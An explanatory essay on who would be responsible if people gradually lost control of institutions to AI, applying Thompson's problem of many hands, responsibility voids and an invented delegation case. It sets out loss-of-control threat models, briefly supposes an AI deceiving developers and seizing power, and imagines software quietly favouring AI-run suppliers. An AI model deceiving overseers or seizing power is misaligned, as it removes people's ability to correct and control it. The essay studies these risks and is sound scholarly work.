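# The problem of many hands and responsibility for gradual AI disempowerment

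## What the problem of many hands is and why gradual loss of control to AI raises it

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of saying who is responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed in different ways. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named it in 1980 in relation to government officials, and philosophers have since applied it to companies, engineering and climate change. It also applies to a newer worry about artificial intelligence (AI), that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state by relying on AI more and more, without anyone seizing power. This process is called gradual disempowerment.

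*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control to AI without anyone intending harm. Most accounts of AI catastrophe involve a sudden event, such as someone using AI to make a biological weapon, or an AI system deceiving its developers for a while and then trying to seize power. In this account, AI improves in small steps and people keep finding uses for it. A firm finds that software picks suppliers better than its own buyers do. A ministry uses AI to clear its backlog. A lonely person finds it more patient than their friends. They all have sensible reasons, but eventually people may still vote and own property while having almost no say in what happens to them.

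### Why institutions need people, and what could change that

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states currently give people a fair amount of what they want, though they don't claim that these institutions are just or please everybody. They call this fit "alignment", a word AI researchers more often use for single AI systems, and trace it to two sources. First, people openly steer institutions when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. Second, institutions need human work and thought to function, so whoever runs them has to keep the people who supply these things reasonably healthy, educated and willing. They give the second source more weight. It is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

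Anyone in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, logistics workers and baristas supply it, mostly out of self-interest. They serve the buyer because the buyer has money, and the buyer has money mainly because somebody needs the buyer's work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP), and according to the paper, labour's share of GDP stayed near 60% for over a century. So the economy has mostly consisted of people making things for other people. If AI does the work, households no longer earn that money as wages, and unless governments redistribute on an unprecedented scale, firms lose much of their reason to make what households want.

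Earlier machines did not have this effect. The power loom and the calculator took over narrow tasks, and people moved on to others. Someone using a calculator still has to know which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, think AI could come to make that kind of judgment too, which would leave people no other jobs to move to. This forecast could be wrong, and the rest of the argument depends heavily on it.

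States depend on people too. They need taxes, soldiers, officials and a public that mostly obeys the law without coercion. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need pushed rulers towards more inclusive institutions. For example, a state that needs skilled workers builds schools, and one that needs a motivated mass army has reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order. The paper's best evidence for what happens when the need weakens comes from "rentier states", which live on oil or similar revenue. Their governments need little taxation, their citizens take less part in politics, and their rulers can buy the loyalty of the elites and the army. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits might drift the same way. The comparison is loose, because oil states still employ human soldiers and clerks, and no historian has studied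 a state with an automated police force and civil service.

Culture is the least obvious of the three. Beliefs, songs and customs have survived only because people passed them on, so a creed that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. That put a rough limit on how much harm an idea could do. If AI systems write, select and pass on a growing share of what circulates, a harmful idea can spread without thriving human communities to pass it on.

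People would let this happen largely because of competition. A company that insists on close human oversight will be slower and more expensive than a rival that doesn't, and will lose ground to it. A human expert takes years to train, whereas anyone with enough computing power can copy a trained AI system. Employers also pay social security contributions and follow safety rules for their staff, but software brings few such costs. States face similar pressure from other states, especially over weapons. Once people believe that AI will take over some line of work, students stop learning it and firms stop teaching it, which makes the takeover faster and more likely.

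Institutions can check one another, as when governments regulate markets or public opinion restrains governments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this kind of influence works just as well in the other direction. They point to the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to shape both policy and attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing people could do the same, and grow richer from the policies they obtain.

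Some remedies shift the weakness elsewhere. A government could deal with lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying every citizen an income. But citizens would then depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them for revenue, so economic leverage would pass from citizens to the government. Similarly, a government that protected citizens from AI-made propaganda by deciding what may circulate would gain a new power over what they hear.

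The paper distinguishes two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps better off than today, but their share of influence shrinks. The paper compares this to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures have little weight within the states around them. This degree of loss could be hard to notice because GDP would keep rising. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues believe that the loss could become practically irreversible, but that people can still prevent it now. Their suggestions include taxes on AI revenue and human oversight of critical decisions, though they regard limits on AI as stopgaps because the more a rule costs, the stronger the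 motive to get round it. They also write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing the loss.

Others had described such a future earlier. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, imagined institutions that use machine learning to pursue whatever they can measure, such as profit or reported crime, until human reasoning can no longer steer them. He doubted there would be a single point at which people agreed that things had gone wrong. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, described a "production web" of automated companies that trade with one another, sell people cheap goods and slowly use up what humans need to live. In Critch's story, competition leads to much the same outcome whether managers or engineers automate their jobs first.

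### Thompson's problem

Critch offers two explanations for such a loss of human control. One is that many agents caused it together, each playing a significant part but none the main one. The other is that competitive pressure caused it. Neither explanation identifies who would answer for the loss, so both raise Thompson's problem of many hands.

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, argues that because many officials contribute in many ways to what a modern state does, it is "difficult to ascribe moral responsibility to any official". Political philosophers at the time often discussed "dirty hands", the predicament of a leader who may have to do wrong for the public good. Thompson objected that they wrote as if the leader acted alone. Real policies pass through many offices, where one person drafts, another advises, a third signs, and several more could have objected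 but didn't. When he republished the argument as a book chapter, Thompson (2004), in *The Problem of Many Hands*, called it difficult "even in principle" to identify who is morally responsible for the result, so better record-keeping might not be enough. He still thought that individual officials could be held to account more often than the usual approaches allow.

Thompson's officials at least belonged to one government, with an organisation chart and files that an investigator could read. The contributors to gradual disempowerment would include engineers, investors, executives, ministers and several billion customers. Some act through organised agents, which are groups such as companies and states that have procedures for forming aims and acting on them. Others, such as AI users as a whole, are an unorganised group with no way of making decisions together. Their contributions would be spread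 over years, and effects in one part of society would reach others. For example, when a manager replaces a purchasing department with software, the lost wages may reduce tax revenue and eventually change what the government needs from its citizens.

Each contribution can also look innocent. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) illustrates this with the tragedy of the commons. Herders share a pasture that none of them owns. Each herder earns more by keeping a full herd, whatever the others do, so they all keep full herds and the pasture is ruined. No single herder's cattle were enough to ruin it or necessary for its ruin, and there is nothing wrong with taking cattle to pasture. Hospitals, banks and ministries that hand decisions to software would be in much the same position, although the damage would be harder for them to see as it built up.

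*Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (2015), by Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart, defines the problem more narrowly. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the book says that the problem arises only where it is reasonable to hold a group responsible for an outcome but not to hold any individual in it responsible. For Thompson, the problem is the difficulty of finding the responsible people, who may well exist. His wider definition suits gradual disempowerment better, because the narrower one would assume from the start that no individual is to blame.

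In later work, Braham and van Hees divide Thompson's difficulty into two problems. The first is a responsibility void, where several people's actions produce an outcome but none of them is responsible for it. The second is fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. Either could explain why an investigator finds no single culprit.

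### Five things "responsible" can mean

Part of the difficulty is that "responsibility" has several meanings. Van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart distinguish five, three about past events and two about the future. *Responsibility beyond Control* (van de Poel and Sand, 2023) illustrates the differences between most of them with an example in which you are talking to someone and suddenly slap them in the face.

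The other person may ask why you did it, and you owe them an answer. This requirement to explain your part in what happened is called accountability. If you explain that you have a condition that causes sudden movements you can't control, you are cleared of blame. The other person was still right to ask, because accountability requires only a reasonable suspicion that you had control over what happened.

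Blameworthiness requires more, because a blameworthy person is a fitting target of blame, and someone who could not control the movement is not. A person can be blameworthy even if nobody should blame them, for example because doing so would be pointless or cruel.

Suppose the slap did real damage. You ought to help and call a doctor, whether or not you were to blame. This obligation to put something right, for instance by repair or compensation, is called liability. H. L. A. Hart tied moral liability to blame, while Tony Honoré thought that causing the harm can sometimes be enough.

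The two forward-looking meanings concern what comes next. A person with a forward-looking responsibility, or duty, ought to see to it that something does or does not happen. If you know about your condition, you might have a duty to warn people or keep your distance. Van de Poel and Sand borrow an account of such duties from the political philosopher Robert Goodin. The person must make sure that a process is under way that will bring about the result, check on it from time to time, and change it if it stops working. They need not do everything themselves, and they can fulfil the duty even if the result does not come about.

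The last meaning, responsibility as a virtue, is a character trait. A person with this trait takes on duties without waiting for someone to assign them, and uses judgement when the duties conflict. The 2015 book connects the trait with care, moral imagination and practical wisdom, and with how professions train their members.

These meanings matter because gradual disempowerment, if it happens at all, is still in the future. We can ask who has a duty to prevent it while people can still change the result, but to ask who *would be* to blame, we have to imagine that it has already happened and nobody can undo it. Someone may have a duty now and never become blameworthy, because they did what they could and it wasn't enough. It also seems possible to be blameworthy without having a duty, as when someone caused part of the damage and now has no power to repair it.

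### When a person is to blame

Blame has the strictest conditions of the five, and philosophers list them differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives two that most philosophers accept, which are control over what one did and adequate knowledge of it. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, asks whether a person's acts or omissions helped to cause the outcome, and whether they acted under compulsion or in ignorance. Braham and van Hees require an autonomous choice, a causal contribution and a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. Together, these lists contain five distinct conditions.

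- **Agency.** The person, or perhaps the organisation, can reflect on reasons and act on them. A small child or a thermostat cannot.
- **Causal contribution.** What the person did, or failed to do, was among the causes of the outcome.
- **Knowledge.** The person knew what the act might lead to, or could and should have known.
- **Control.** The act was the person's own doing. A seizure or a gun to the head takes this away.
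- **A reasonable alternative.** The person could have done something else without an unreasonable sacrifice.

The last two overlap, and whether blame needs both is disputed. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose theory van de Poel and Sand build on, say that blame does not require the ability to act otherwise. It is enough that the act came from the person's own capacity to respond to reasons. Braham and van Hees require that the person had a reasonable alternative. The difference could matter a great deal to an executive who says that the market left no choice. Such an executive weighed reasons and acted on them, and so seems to have had control in Fischer and Ravizza's sense. On Braham and van Hees's view, blame would also depend on whether bankruptcy counts as a reasonable alternative.

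Braham and van Hees keep their analysis manageable by assuming that everyone knows which outcome follows from each combination of actions, and is unsure only about what the others will do. Herders might come close to meeting this assumption, but people who hand decisions to AI would not, because they also don't know how many such decisions society can hand over and still recover.

### The delegation case

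The delegation case is an invented example for testing these conditions with specific numbers. An AI developer offers to sell a system to 100 large organisations. The system can take over an organisation's main decisions, such as whom to hire, where to invest and which suppliers to use. Each organisation decides separately whether to delegate. A regulator allows the sale. The legislature could restrict this kind of delegation but does not. Citizens use the organisations' services.

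People can still take the decisions back until 60 organisations have delegated. Perhaps by then too few people remember how to do the work, and everyone else's business depends on the system's speed. Nobody in the case knows that the threshold is 60. In the end, 90 organisations delegate and 10 do not.

The case is much simpler than reality. Human influence would more likely fade over a long period than vanish with the sixtieth signature, and Kulveit and colleagues list where such thresholds lie as an open research problem. The case also leaves out most of what they say about culture and about how companies use their wealth to change policy. The benefit of simplifying is that the case can stipulate facts that people would dispute for decades in a real history.

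Several of those facts affect whether the conditions of blame are met. Ninety organisations delegated, thirty more than it took, so any one of them can say that its refusal would have changed nothing. Because the threshold was hidden, everyone can plead ignorance, though some were better placed than others to wonder whether there was a limit. An organisation that refused might have lost business to those that delegated. The regulator and the legislature delegated nothing themselves, so any blame would have to rest on what they permitted or failed to do. Citizens are by far the largest group and the only one with no procedure for deciding together, and each bought a service that was on sale legally.

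The other meanings of responsibility raise different questions about the same people. One could ask the developer to explain what it told its customers, without accusing it of anything. One could ask who should pay to retrain people to do the work, if retraining would still help. One could also ask who should have been tracking how many organisations had delegated, back when 30 had done so and 70 had not.

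## The view that no individual is responsible

Everyone in the delegation case has some excuse, whether the hidden threshold, the competition or the fact that one refusal would have changed nothing. Some philosophers think that all of these excuses could be good, although we usually suspect that somebody's excuse is bad when everybody has one. If they are right, people would have lost control of their institutions through their own actions, and no individual would be to blame.

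### Climate change as the model case

Van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart's definition of the problem of many hands requires that a group be responsible while none of its members is. Climate change is one of their two worked examples, according to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. In *Collective Responsibility in the Cooperative Governance of Climate Change*, Piazza (2021) adopts van de Poel's analysis and asks whether a person who contributes to warming is capable of moral agency, has any real effect on the outcome, and does anything wrong.

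A competent adult who drives to work in a petrol car is capable of moral agency, but her effect on global warming is more doubtful. Piazza draws on the philosopher Baylor Johnson, who argued that someone who cuts back alone in a tragedy of the commons can't reasonably expect to save the resource. Cutting back mostly benefits people with fewer scruples, and everyone else can see that the same would happen if they cut back. On wrongdoing, Piazza cites Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who found no plausible moral principle that condemns her drive. Her exhaust is neither enough to cause global warming nor necessary for it, and she intends no harm. Warming also emerges from total emissions once they pass certain thresholds, so nobody can work out her share by dividing the damage by the number of drivers.

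Unlike any individual, humanity as a whole could prevent climate change, and Piazza thinks that it is to blame for causing it. He compares this to the herders, none of whom gains by being the only one to keep fewer cattle, although all of them would gain if they all did. Piazza thinks that a group can similarly have moral reasons that its members don't.

The argument applies even to people who know the risks, since a driver may have read every climate report and still be right that her own trip changes nothing. It carries over only partly to the delegation case. If it carried over fully, nobody would have become blameworthy even if a newspaper had published the threshold of 60 in advance. The difference is that the driver is one of hundreds of millions, whereas 60 organisations were enough to end human control, so each one supplied a sizeable part of what it took. A large hospital that refuses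 may also make other hospitals wonder why. In both respects, individual citizens seem much closer to the driver than to the organisations.

Van de Poel and colleagues describe five versions of the problem, one for each meaning of responsibility, so the driver could escape one kind and still bear another. If Johnson and Sinnott-Armstrong are right, she escapes blame. She mostly escapes liability too, because even if causing harm can be enough for liability, as Honoré thought, someone would have to connect her exhaust to a particular flood. She is still accountable to a modest degree, because she controls her own driving and other people can reasonably ask her to explain it. She can also still have responsibility as a virtue, since a person can have that trait whatever happens to the climate.

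It is harder to say who has a duty to act. Piazza presents his argument as one about forward-looking responsibility, and concludes that individuals have none for preventing climate change. That conclusion seems too hasty, because whether the driver's own emissions are wrong matters for blame, but a person can have a duty to stop something they did nothing to cause. Johnson's point also concerns only people who cut back alone, so the driver may still have a duty to vote for a carbon tax or help organise her neighbours.

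The claim that the group is responsible is open to doubt. As *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* explains, "collective responsibility" can mean that each of several people bears responsibility, or that a collective agent such as an organisation does. Van de Poel's definition excludes the first meaning, and the world's drivers do not fit the second because they are not an organisation. Piazza counts humanity as an agent only "as long as" it achieves some coordination. The 2015 book answers this by including groups that have no common aim but could reasonably be expected to organise themselves to prevent harm. Its case study is a manure-processing plant in the Netherlands, which involved farmers, agricultural organisations and a ministry.

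*What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* contains an objection to treating such a group as responsible. An unorganised group has nothing apart from its members that could bear responsibility. If they all ought to have cooperated and didn't, each of them is responsible for that. If none of them had a duty to cooperate, it is hard to see what the group did wrong. The objection would be especially hard to answer in the case of the hundred organisations, because their directors could all have met in one room.

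So the view is more defensible without the claim about the group. The view is then only that responsibility voids exist, whether or not there is a group to blame.

### A missed meeting and a committee

Braham and van Hees give a small example in *Voids or Fragmentation*. Two friends have an appointment but forgot to discuss where to meet. The two possible places, Grand Central Station and Café Central, are equally likely, and neither knows which the other will choose. One goes to the station, the other to the café, and they miss each other.

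Both friends acted freely and helped cause the failure, since either could have made the meeting happen by choosing the other place. But neither had a safer option. The friend at the station had a 50% chance of missing the other and would have had the same chance at the café. Braham and van Hees hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had an alternative that was less likely to contribute to it (the avoidance condition), so neither friend is responsible for the missed meeting, though each is still responsible for going where they did.

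The void disappears when the odds change. Suppose the friend who went to the station knew that the other one likes the café, and put the chance of finding him at the café at 70%. Going to the station then carried a 70% chance of contributing to a missed meeting, against 30% for the café, so the friend who went to the station anyway is responsible. The starting point also matters. Either friend could have asked about the place when they made the appointment, and most people would look for the fault there, but the model begins after that conversation.

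Failing to meet a friend is a minor misfortune, but other failures to coordinate can do serious damage. Braham and van Hees cite the economist Samuel Bowles, who describes an example from share-cropping in India and argues that failure to coordinate is one source of poverty. They also object to responsibility voids on practical grounds, because if somebody is always responsible for a serious harm, then somebody has a reason to prevent it from happening again.

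The other well-known example comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. A committee votes separately on several connected questions. Suppose three academics, Ana, Ben and Carla, are deciding whether a colleague should get tenure, a permanent post. The university requires excellent research, teaching and service.

| | Research excellent? | Teaching excellent? | Service excellent? | Tenure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
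| Ana | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Carla | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Result | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, under the rules |

The colleague gets tenure although all three members think he shouldn't. Pettit claims that none of them can be responsible for the verdict, because each opposed it and answered every question honestly.

Braham and van Hees disagree, because the members could have voted tactically. If Ana had also voted no on teaching, her vote and Ben's would have defeated that requirement by two to one, and the colleague would not have got tenure. Ben and Carla had similar options. Braham and van Hees consider tactical voting a reasonable alternative, so they hold the members responsible. They call Pettit's example a normative void, since the void exists only if morality forbids people to vote against their honest opinion. Whether it does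 probably depends on the setting. Few people would mind a tactical vote about the colour of the office carpet, but a juror who denies a fact to get the verdict they want is breaking an oath.

The delegation case as it stands does not resemble the missed meeting, because an organisation that refused added nothing to the count, so refusing was the safer option. We would have to change the facts to get a void of this kind. Suppose human control survives only if nearly all the organisations adopt the same emergency procedure for taking decisions back. There are two equally good procedures, everyone has to choose at the same time, and the organisations split evenly, so nobody could have chosen better. Alternatively, suppose refusing is just as dangerous as delegating, because any organisation that refuses goes bankrupt and its customers move to rivals that use the system, so the same decisions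 pass to AI either way. Critch's production web comes close to this, and executives often talk as if it were true of their industry, though in the delegation case we would want to know what happened to the ten organisations that refused.

For the case to resemble Pettit's committee, some moral rule has to forbid the safer option. The organisations don't vote on a joint verdict, but their directors may have obligations that work in the same way as the duty to vote honestly. Suppose a hospital director has good evidence that the system diagnoses patients better than her staff do. She doesn't want a society run by AI, but refusing to use the system would mean giving her patients worse care. If that would be wrong, she had no reasonable alternative, and if all ninety directors were in her position, there would be a responsibility void. This seems the most likely way for one to arise in gradual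 disempowerment, because it requires only that people do their jobs conscientiously. However, it is unlikely to cover all ninety, because an investment firm that delegates to raise its returns by half a percentage point has no comparable duty to do so.

The legislature could also repeat the committee's mistake by voting separately on whether the system is accurate, whether people could take the decisions back, and whether the savings justify the risk. All three motions could pass even if every party rejected one of them and therefore opposed delegation.

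Ignorance can also produce voids. In what Braham and van Hees call an epistemic void, everyone has good grounds for a false belief that rules out the danger. A teaching case from Delft University of Technology has roughly this form. A scientist studies a new fire-resistant material, and a designer hired by the director of the fire brigade makes firefighters' clothing from it. The material turns out to cause cancer when it touches washing powder, and the man who cleans the clothing dies. The course attributes the difficulty of naming a culprit to the number of people involved, but their ignorance seems to matter more. If the designer had known about the washing powder, few people would hesitate to blame her.

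Braham and van Hees once thought that epistemic voids were too peculiar to worry about. They now say that this is unconvincing outside committees. Even so, the excuse is hard to qualify for. In the delegation case, the organisations would have needed good grounds for being certain that there was no threshold. Not knowing that it was 60 would not be enough.

### Whether AI creates a new gap

The problems described so far could arise with a technology that makes no decisions. AI seems to add another, which the philosopher Andreas Matthias described in 2004. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does because they determine how it behaves. But a machine that learns can change its behaviour in ways neither can predict. They then lack the control that blame requires, and the machine itself isn't a fitting target of blame. The result is a machine responsibility gap,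 in which an AI system does harm and no human meets the usual conditions of blame for it.

Llorca Albareda (2024), in *Uncovering the Gap*, argues that this gap reduces to one of two older problems, depending on whether an AI system is a moral agent that can bear responsibility. If it is, we should think of it in terms of responsible collective agency, much as some philosophers think of companies. If it is an agent that can't bear responsibility, or no moral agent at all, we have to look for responsibility among the humans around it, which raises the problem of many hands.

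Suppose a hiring system keeps rejecting qualified applicants over fifty. Unless the system can bear responsibility, an investigator would have to look for it among the people who collected the training data, the engineers who chose the system's objective, the sales staff who described it to customers, and the manager who stopped checking its decisions. Perhaps none of them foresaw the result or could have controlled it alone. The same problem could arise without AI, for example with a printed hiring manual that four departments wrote over ten years.

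Llorca Albareda published the argument as an extended abstract, which outlines the reduction without defending every step. One kind of case is hard to fit into it. A programmer might gather the data, train a system and run it entirely by herself, and the system might then do some harm that she could not have predicted. Only one person is involved, but Matthias's problem remains. One could answer that she is to blame for running something so unpredictable. That might be right, but it would close the gap without using the idea of many hands.

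Machine responsibility gaps matter less for gradual disempowerment than one might expect. The software in the delegation case could work perfectly, choosing the best suppliers and treating every applicant fairly, and people would still be unable to take their decisions back once sixty organisations had delegated. That loss comes from human decisions to delegate. A machine responsibility gap could open later if the systems' own choices reduced human influence further. For example, one organisation's software might start favouring suppliers that also run on AI because they answer faster. No manager would have asked for this, and possibly none would notice. The software's choice would then add a step between a human decision and its effects.

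Llorca Albareda accepts that AI gives people new things to be responsible for, such as large, complex databases and the criteria that developers use in training. He also accepts that AI has a wider reach than other technologies because there are so many systems in so many places. That reach could sometimes make it easier to find the people responsible. The ninety organisations all bought the same system from one developer, whereas human purchasing departments would each have had their own habits. If the system's training gave it a preference for AI-run suppliers, an investigator could start with a single team.

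The prospect of a responsibility gap might also encourage people to delegate decisions. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* deals with conflicts in which any decision involves a tragic trade-off. One response is to accept that the decision is ours and live with the consequences. A hospital administrator who has to decide which patients wait for surgery might instead prefer to leave the choice to software because no person would then be responsible for it.

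### Whether the outcome is too broad

The main objection is that a responsibility void may come from describing the outcome too broadly. It may well be true that nobody is responsible for "the loss of human control", but the developer may be responsible for selling the system without studying what would happen once most organisations had it. A narrower description can help with climate change too. *Robust Individual Responsibility for Climate Harms* treats collective responsibility without individual responsibility as a puzzle, and part of its proposed solution is that people are responsible for the expected contribution of their emissions. The driver could then be responsible for that contribution without having caused global warming.

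Braham and van Hees consider a related worry about their own theorem, which shows that any procedure without a dictator allows either voids or fragmented responsibility. The theorem treats every feature of an outcome as something for which a person might be responsible, even whether the candidate who got the job is bald, and a void about baldness wouldn't trouble anyone. They reply that their proof doesn't need all of these features, so the voids are unlikely to be confined to trivial ones, but they leave the question of which features matter to later work.

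People can also be to blame for an outcome that is too large for any one person's conduct to explain. In an example from *Being implicated*, an earthquake brings down a man's house and a beam pins him to the floor. Three passers-by, unaware of one another, hear him calling, but each walks on because the weather is unpleasant and the site looks dirty. He dies. Two people could have lifted the beam, but one person could neither have lifted it alone nor got the others to help. So no single passer-by's indifference explains the death, yet it seems fitting to be indignant with all three about the death itself. The example counts against inferring that no one is responsible merely because many people contributed. It doesn't apply to the two friends or the conscientious hospital director, who, unlike the passers-by, did not behave badly.

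Someone who believes in voids can reply that the narrower descriptions leave out most of the harm. If each of the ninety organisations admits to a small fault, such as signing the contract after a careless risk assessment, each might deserve a reprimand. But ninety reprimands seem too little for a society's loss of the power to govern itself, and no one else is left to blame for the rest. Many people feel something like this after a disaster. However, anyone who makes this reply concedes that individuals are responsible for something, and claims only that their responsibility falls short of the harm. They also assume that blame comes in amounts that should add up to the damage, which is doubtful, because when two people push a third off a cliff together, we don't blame each of them for half a death.

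## The view that individuals stay responsible for their own part

Thompson, who named the problem of many hands, argued in 1980 that we can still hold individual officials responsible by looking closely at the excuses each one gives. This position required him to reject two simpler approaches, blaming the person at the top and blaming everybody.

### Why not blame the person at the top, or everyone

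Under the hierarchical model, the person with the highest authority is responsible for whatever an organisation does. According to Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of student notes on the 1980 article, Thompson objected that real politics doesn't follow such neat chains of command. Leaders also have only imperfect control over the people who work for them. The notes are anonymous, and their host does not vouch for their accuracy.

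The model can suit leaders. Thompson observes that when a leader publicly accepts full responsibility, the public feels reassured that someone is in charge, the leader looks courageous, and people often stop asking who did what. In politics, the leader typically suffers few consequences. If the head of a hospital chain went on television and took full responsibility for handing its decisions to AI, viewers would still not know who dismissed the staff who could have taken those decisions back. In the delegation case, nobody has authority over all ninety organisations, the developer and the legislature, so there is no person at the top to blame for the loss as a whole.

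On the collective model, either every member of the group is equally responsible or the group itself is. Neither version accounts for the common view that people who fought a policy are less to blame than people who pushed it through. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, illustrates this with the frauds at Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office. He writes that it matters a great deal whether someone was the director who ordered secret accounts, the head of finance who condoned the deposits, or a statistician just processing data. He thinks that holding every member to account works only in special circumstances, such as in a small cabinet.

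Many people would find the collective model attractive for gradual disempowerment, since nearly everyone would have used AI. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, quotes the political scientist Herbert Kaufman's remark about bureaucratic inefficiency that "we all have a hand in it". Thompson's practical objection is that if everyone is responsible, no one is likely to do anything about it. He accepts fining a company or condemning its conduct, but objects to stopping there, partly because individual members end up bearing the consequences anyway.

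Bovens thinks the hierarchical model, which starts at the top, may work well enough for getting an explanation, because a minister can explain a failure to parliament and then question the civil servants below. He sees the moral problem mainly at the next stage, when someone passes judgment and hands out penalties. There he prefers to judge people by what they contributed, whatever their formal position.

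### What makes an official responsible

Thompson's own model is personal responsibility, which has two criteria. The causal criterion requires that an official helped to cause the outcome, and the volitional criterion requires that the official did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Thompson says a wide range of moral theories share these criteria.

The causal criterion is easy to meet. *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity*, Dobel's (1988) review of the book in which Thompson revised the argument, quotes Thompson's description of the criterion as "deliberately weak". A person counts as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without that person's act or omission. Thompson relaxes even this test for cases like the delegation case, in which the outcome would have happened even if any one person had refused. So dozens of people may meet the criterion, including the lawyer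 who cleared a contract and the manager who could have queried it.

A person can be one cause of a harm without being its main cause or being responsible for everything that followed. Thompson, following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, picks out the important causes by asking what we could expect of someone in that person's position. An oil company executive may have contributed less to a spill than the workers on the rig, but if the executive neglected a duty, we can still cite that neglect as one of the most important causes.

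The volitional criterion allows for degrees of responsibility. According to Dobel, Thompson defends several common intuitions about people in large institutions. Those who protested a policy are less responsible than those who pushed it, and people with more knowledge or more resources to act are more responsible. People whose office required them to act are responsible even if they did nothing. Thompson notes that we can rank people this way without dividing compensation in the same proportions.

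### The excuses officials give

Thompson borrowed his method from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who studied real excuses to understand how people judge one another. According to Wikisum, Thompson discussed several excuses that American officials had used.

Some officials deny that they were a cause of the harm at all, most commonly by saying that someone else would have done the same thing. Thompson mostly rejects this excuse because everyone in the office could use it in turn. It may succeed if the harm was slight, or if the official can add that a replacement would have done worse. In his notes, Thompson gives the example of Gerstein, a Nazi officer who stayed in his post to keep a worse man out of it.

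Other officials say, "It's not my job." This excuse removes blame if their job really was remote from the decision. At a hospital that delegates admissions to AI, a payroll clerk can truthfully say this, but the head of admissions can't.

Advisers can offer a related excuse, that someone else made the final decision. Thompson thinks this excuse sometimes works but never automatically, since much depends on how influential the adviser was. If a board has followed a consultant's last twenty recommendations and he advises it to delegate to AI, he has a much weaker excuse than a junior analyst whose memo was one of a dozen the board considered.

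The remaining excuses concern the official's state of mind or freedom. Ignorance excuses an official only if it was genuine and neither deliberate nor careless. Officials who say they were under pressure or had only bad options may deserve less blame, but they seldom escape it altogether.

### "I had no choice"

People would probably give this last excuse most often after a gradual loss of control, because competition would be a large part of the cause. Few of them would have acted under threat of violence. Thompson suggests that when officials say they had no choice, they usually mean that they did not choose their options. He compares them to Aristotle's sea captain, who is caught in a storm he did not choose but still decides whether to throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. So a person with only bad options is still responsible for picking one, and anyone who blames or praises them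 has to specify what else they could realistically have done.

Thompson applies this to the American officials who regulated offshore drilling before the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. They may have had to let oil companies take the greater risks of drilling in deep water, but they still had the authority to make the companies spend more on safety in return. He also doesn't excuse the rating agencies that gave high marks to nearly worthless mortgage securities before the financial crisis. The banks put relentless pressure on them, and one agency, Moody's, earned nearly half its revenue from such ratings in the year before the collapse. But the agencies could have lowered the ratings earlier, and when they eventually had to, the consequences were worse for everyone.

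Thompson does not say exactly how much someone must stand to lose to be excused, though half of a company's revenue is evidently not enough. He has suggested judging officials by what a reasonable bureaucrat could have accomplished in the same circumstances. This presumably rules out demanding heroism, but people will disagree about what counts as heroism.

It seems sensible to weigh what a person would lose by refusing against the harm at stake and the chance that refusing would help. Losing a year's bonus is a poor excuse for helping to end human control over institutions if the person could see that outcome coming, but losing their home for a one-in-a-million chance of making a difference is a much better one.

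How someone came to have only bad options also matters. As Dobel recounts, Thompson does not blame Abe Beame for the measures he had to take to control the fiscal crisis he inherited as mayor of New York. But Beame had earlier been the city's controller and budget director, and Thompson gives him a large share of the blame for the accounting practices that led to the crisis. Similarly, a director who dismisses the whole purchasing department in March can't use the lack of staff as an excuse in November.

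These considerations affect people in the delegation case differently. Suppose an engineer at the AI developer thinks someone should study what would happen if most large organisations used the system, and her manager replies that there is no time before the launch. If she stays, how far she has chosen to take part depends partly on what she would lose by resigning. An engineer with savings and other job offers would lose little, whereas one whose visa depends on her employer may have to take her children out of the country. Resigning might also achieve nothing if the company can replace her within a month.

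The engineer has other options, such as putting her objection in writing or going to the regulator, though she may suffer for these too. When the Air Force budget analyst Ernest Fitzgerald exposed cost overruns on the C-5A aircraft, he was harassed and transferred, but he kept going. Thompson, as Dobel presents him, holds that people who know about a wrong but lack the power to correct it ought at least to try to persuade others. An engineer who tries and fails is less to blame than the manager who overruled her. If the manager also punishes her for speaking up, he is more to blame, and every colleague who then stays quiet has a better excuse.

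A director of one of the ninety organisations has more power than the engineer and can usually better afford to lose her job. She may say that if she refuses to delegate, the shareholders will replace her with someone who will. This is mostly the excuse that someone else would have done it anyway. She would also lose her job, but losing a well-paid post is rarely a terrible hardship.

She has a better argument if refusing would bankrupt the company and put 4,000 people out of work. But then she is arguing that delegating was the right decision, not that she was unable to refuse, and we can ask whether she weighed the danger against those jobs or never considered it. We can also ask what else she could have done while delegating, as Thompson asks about the drilling regulators. She could have kept a small team practiced at doing the work themselves, for example, or lobbied for a rule that also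 applied to her competitors.

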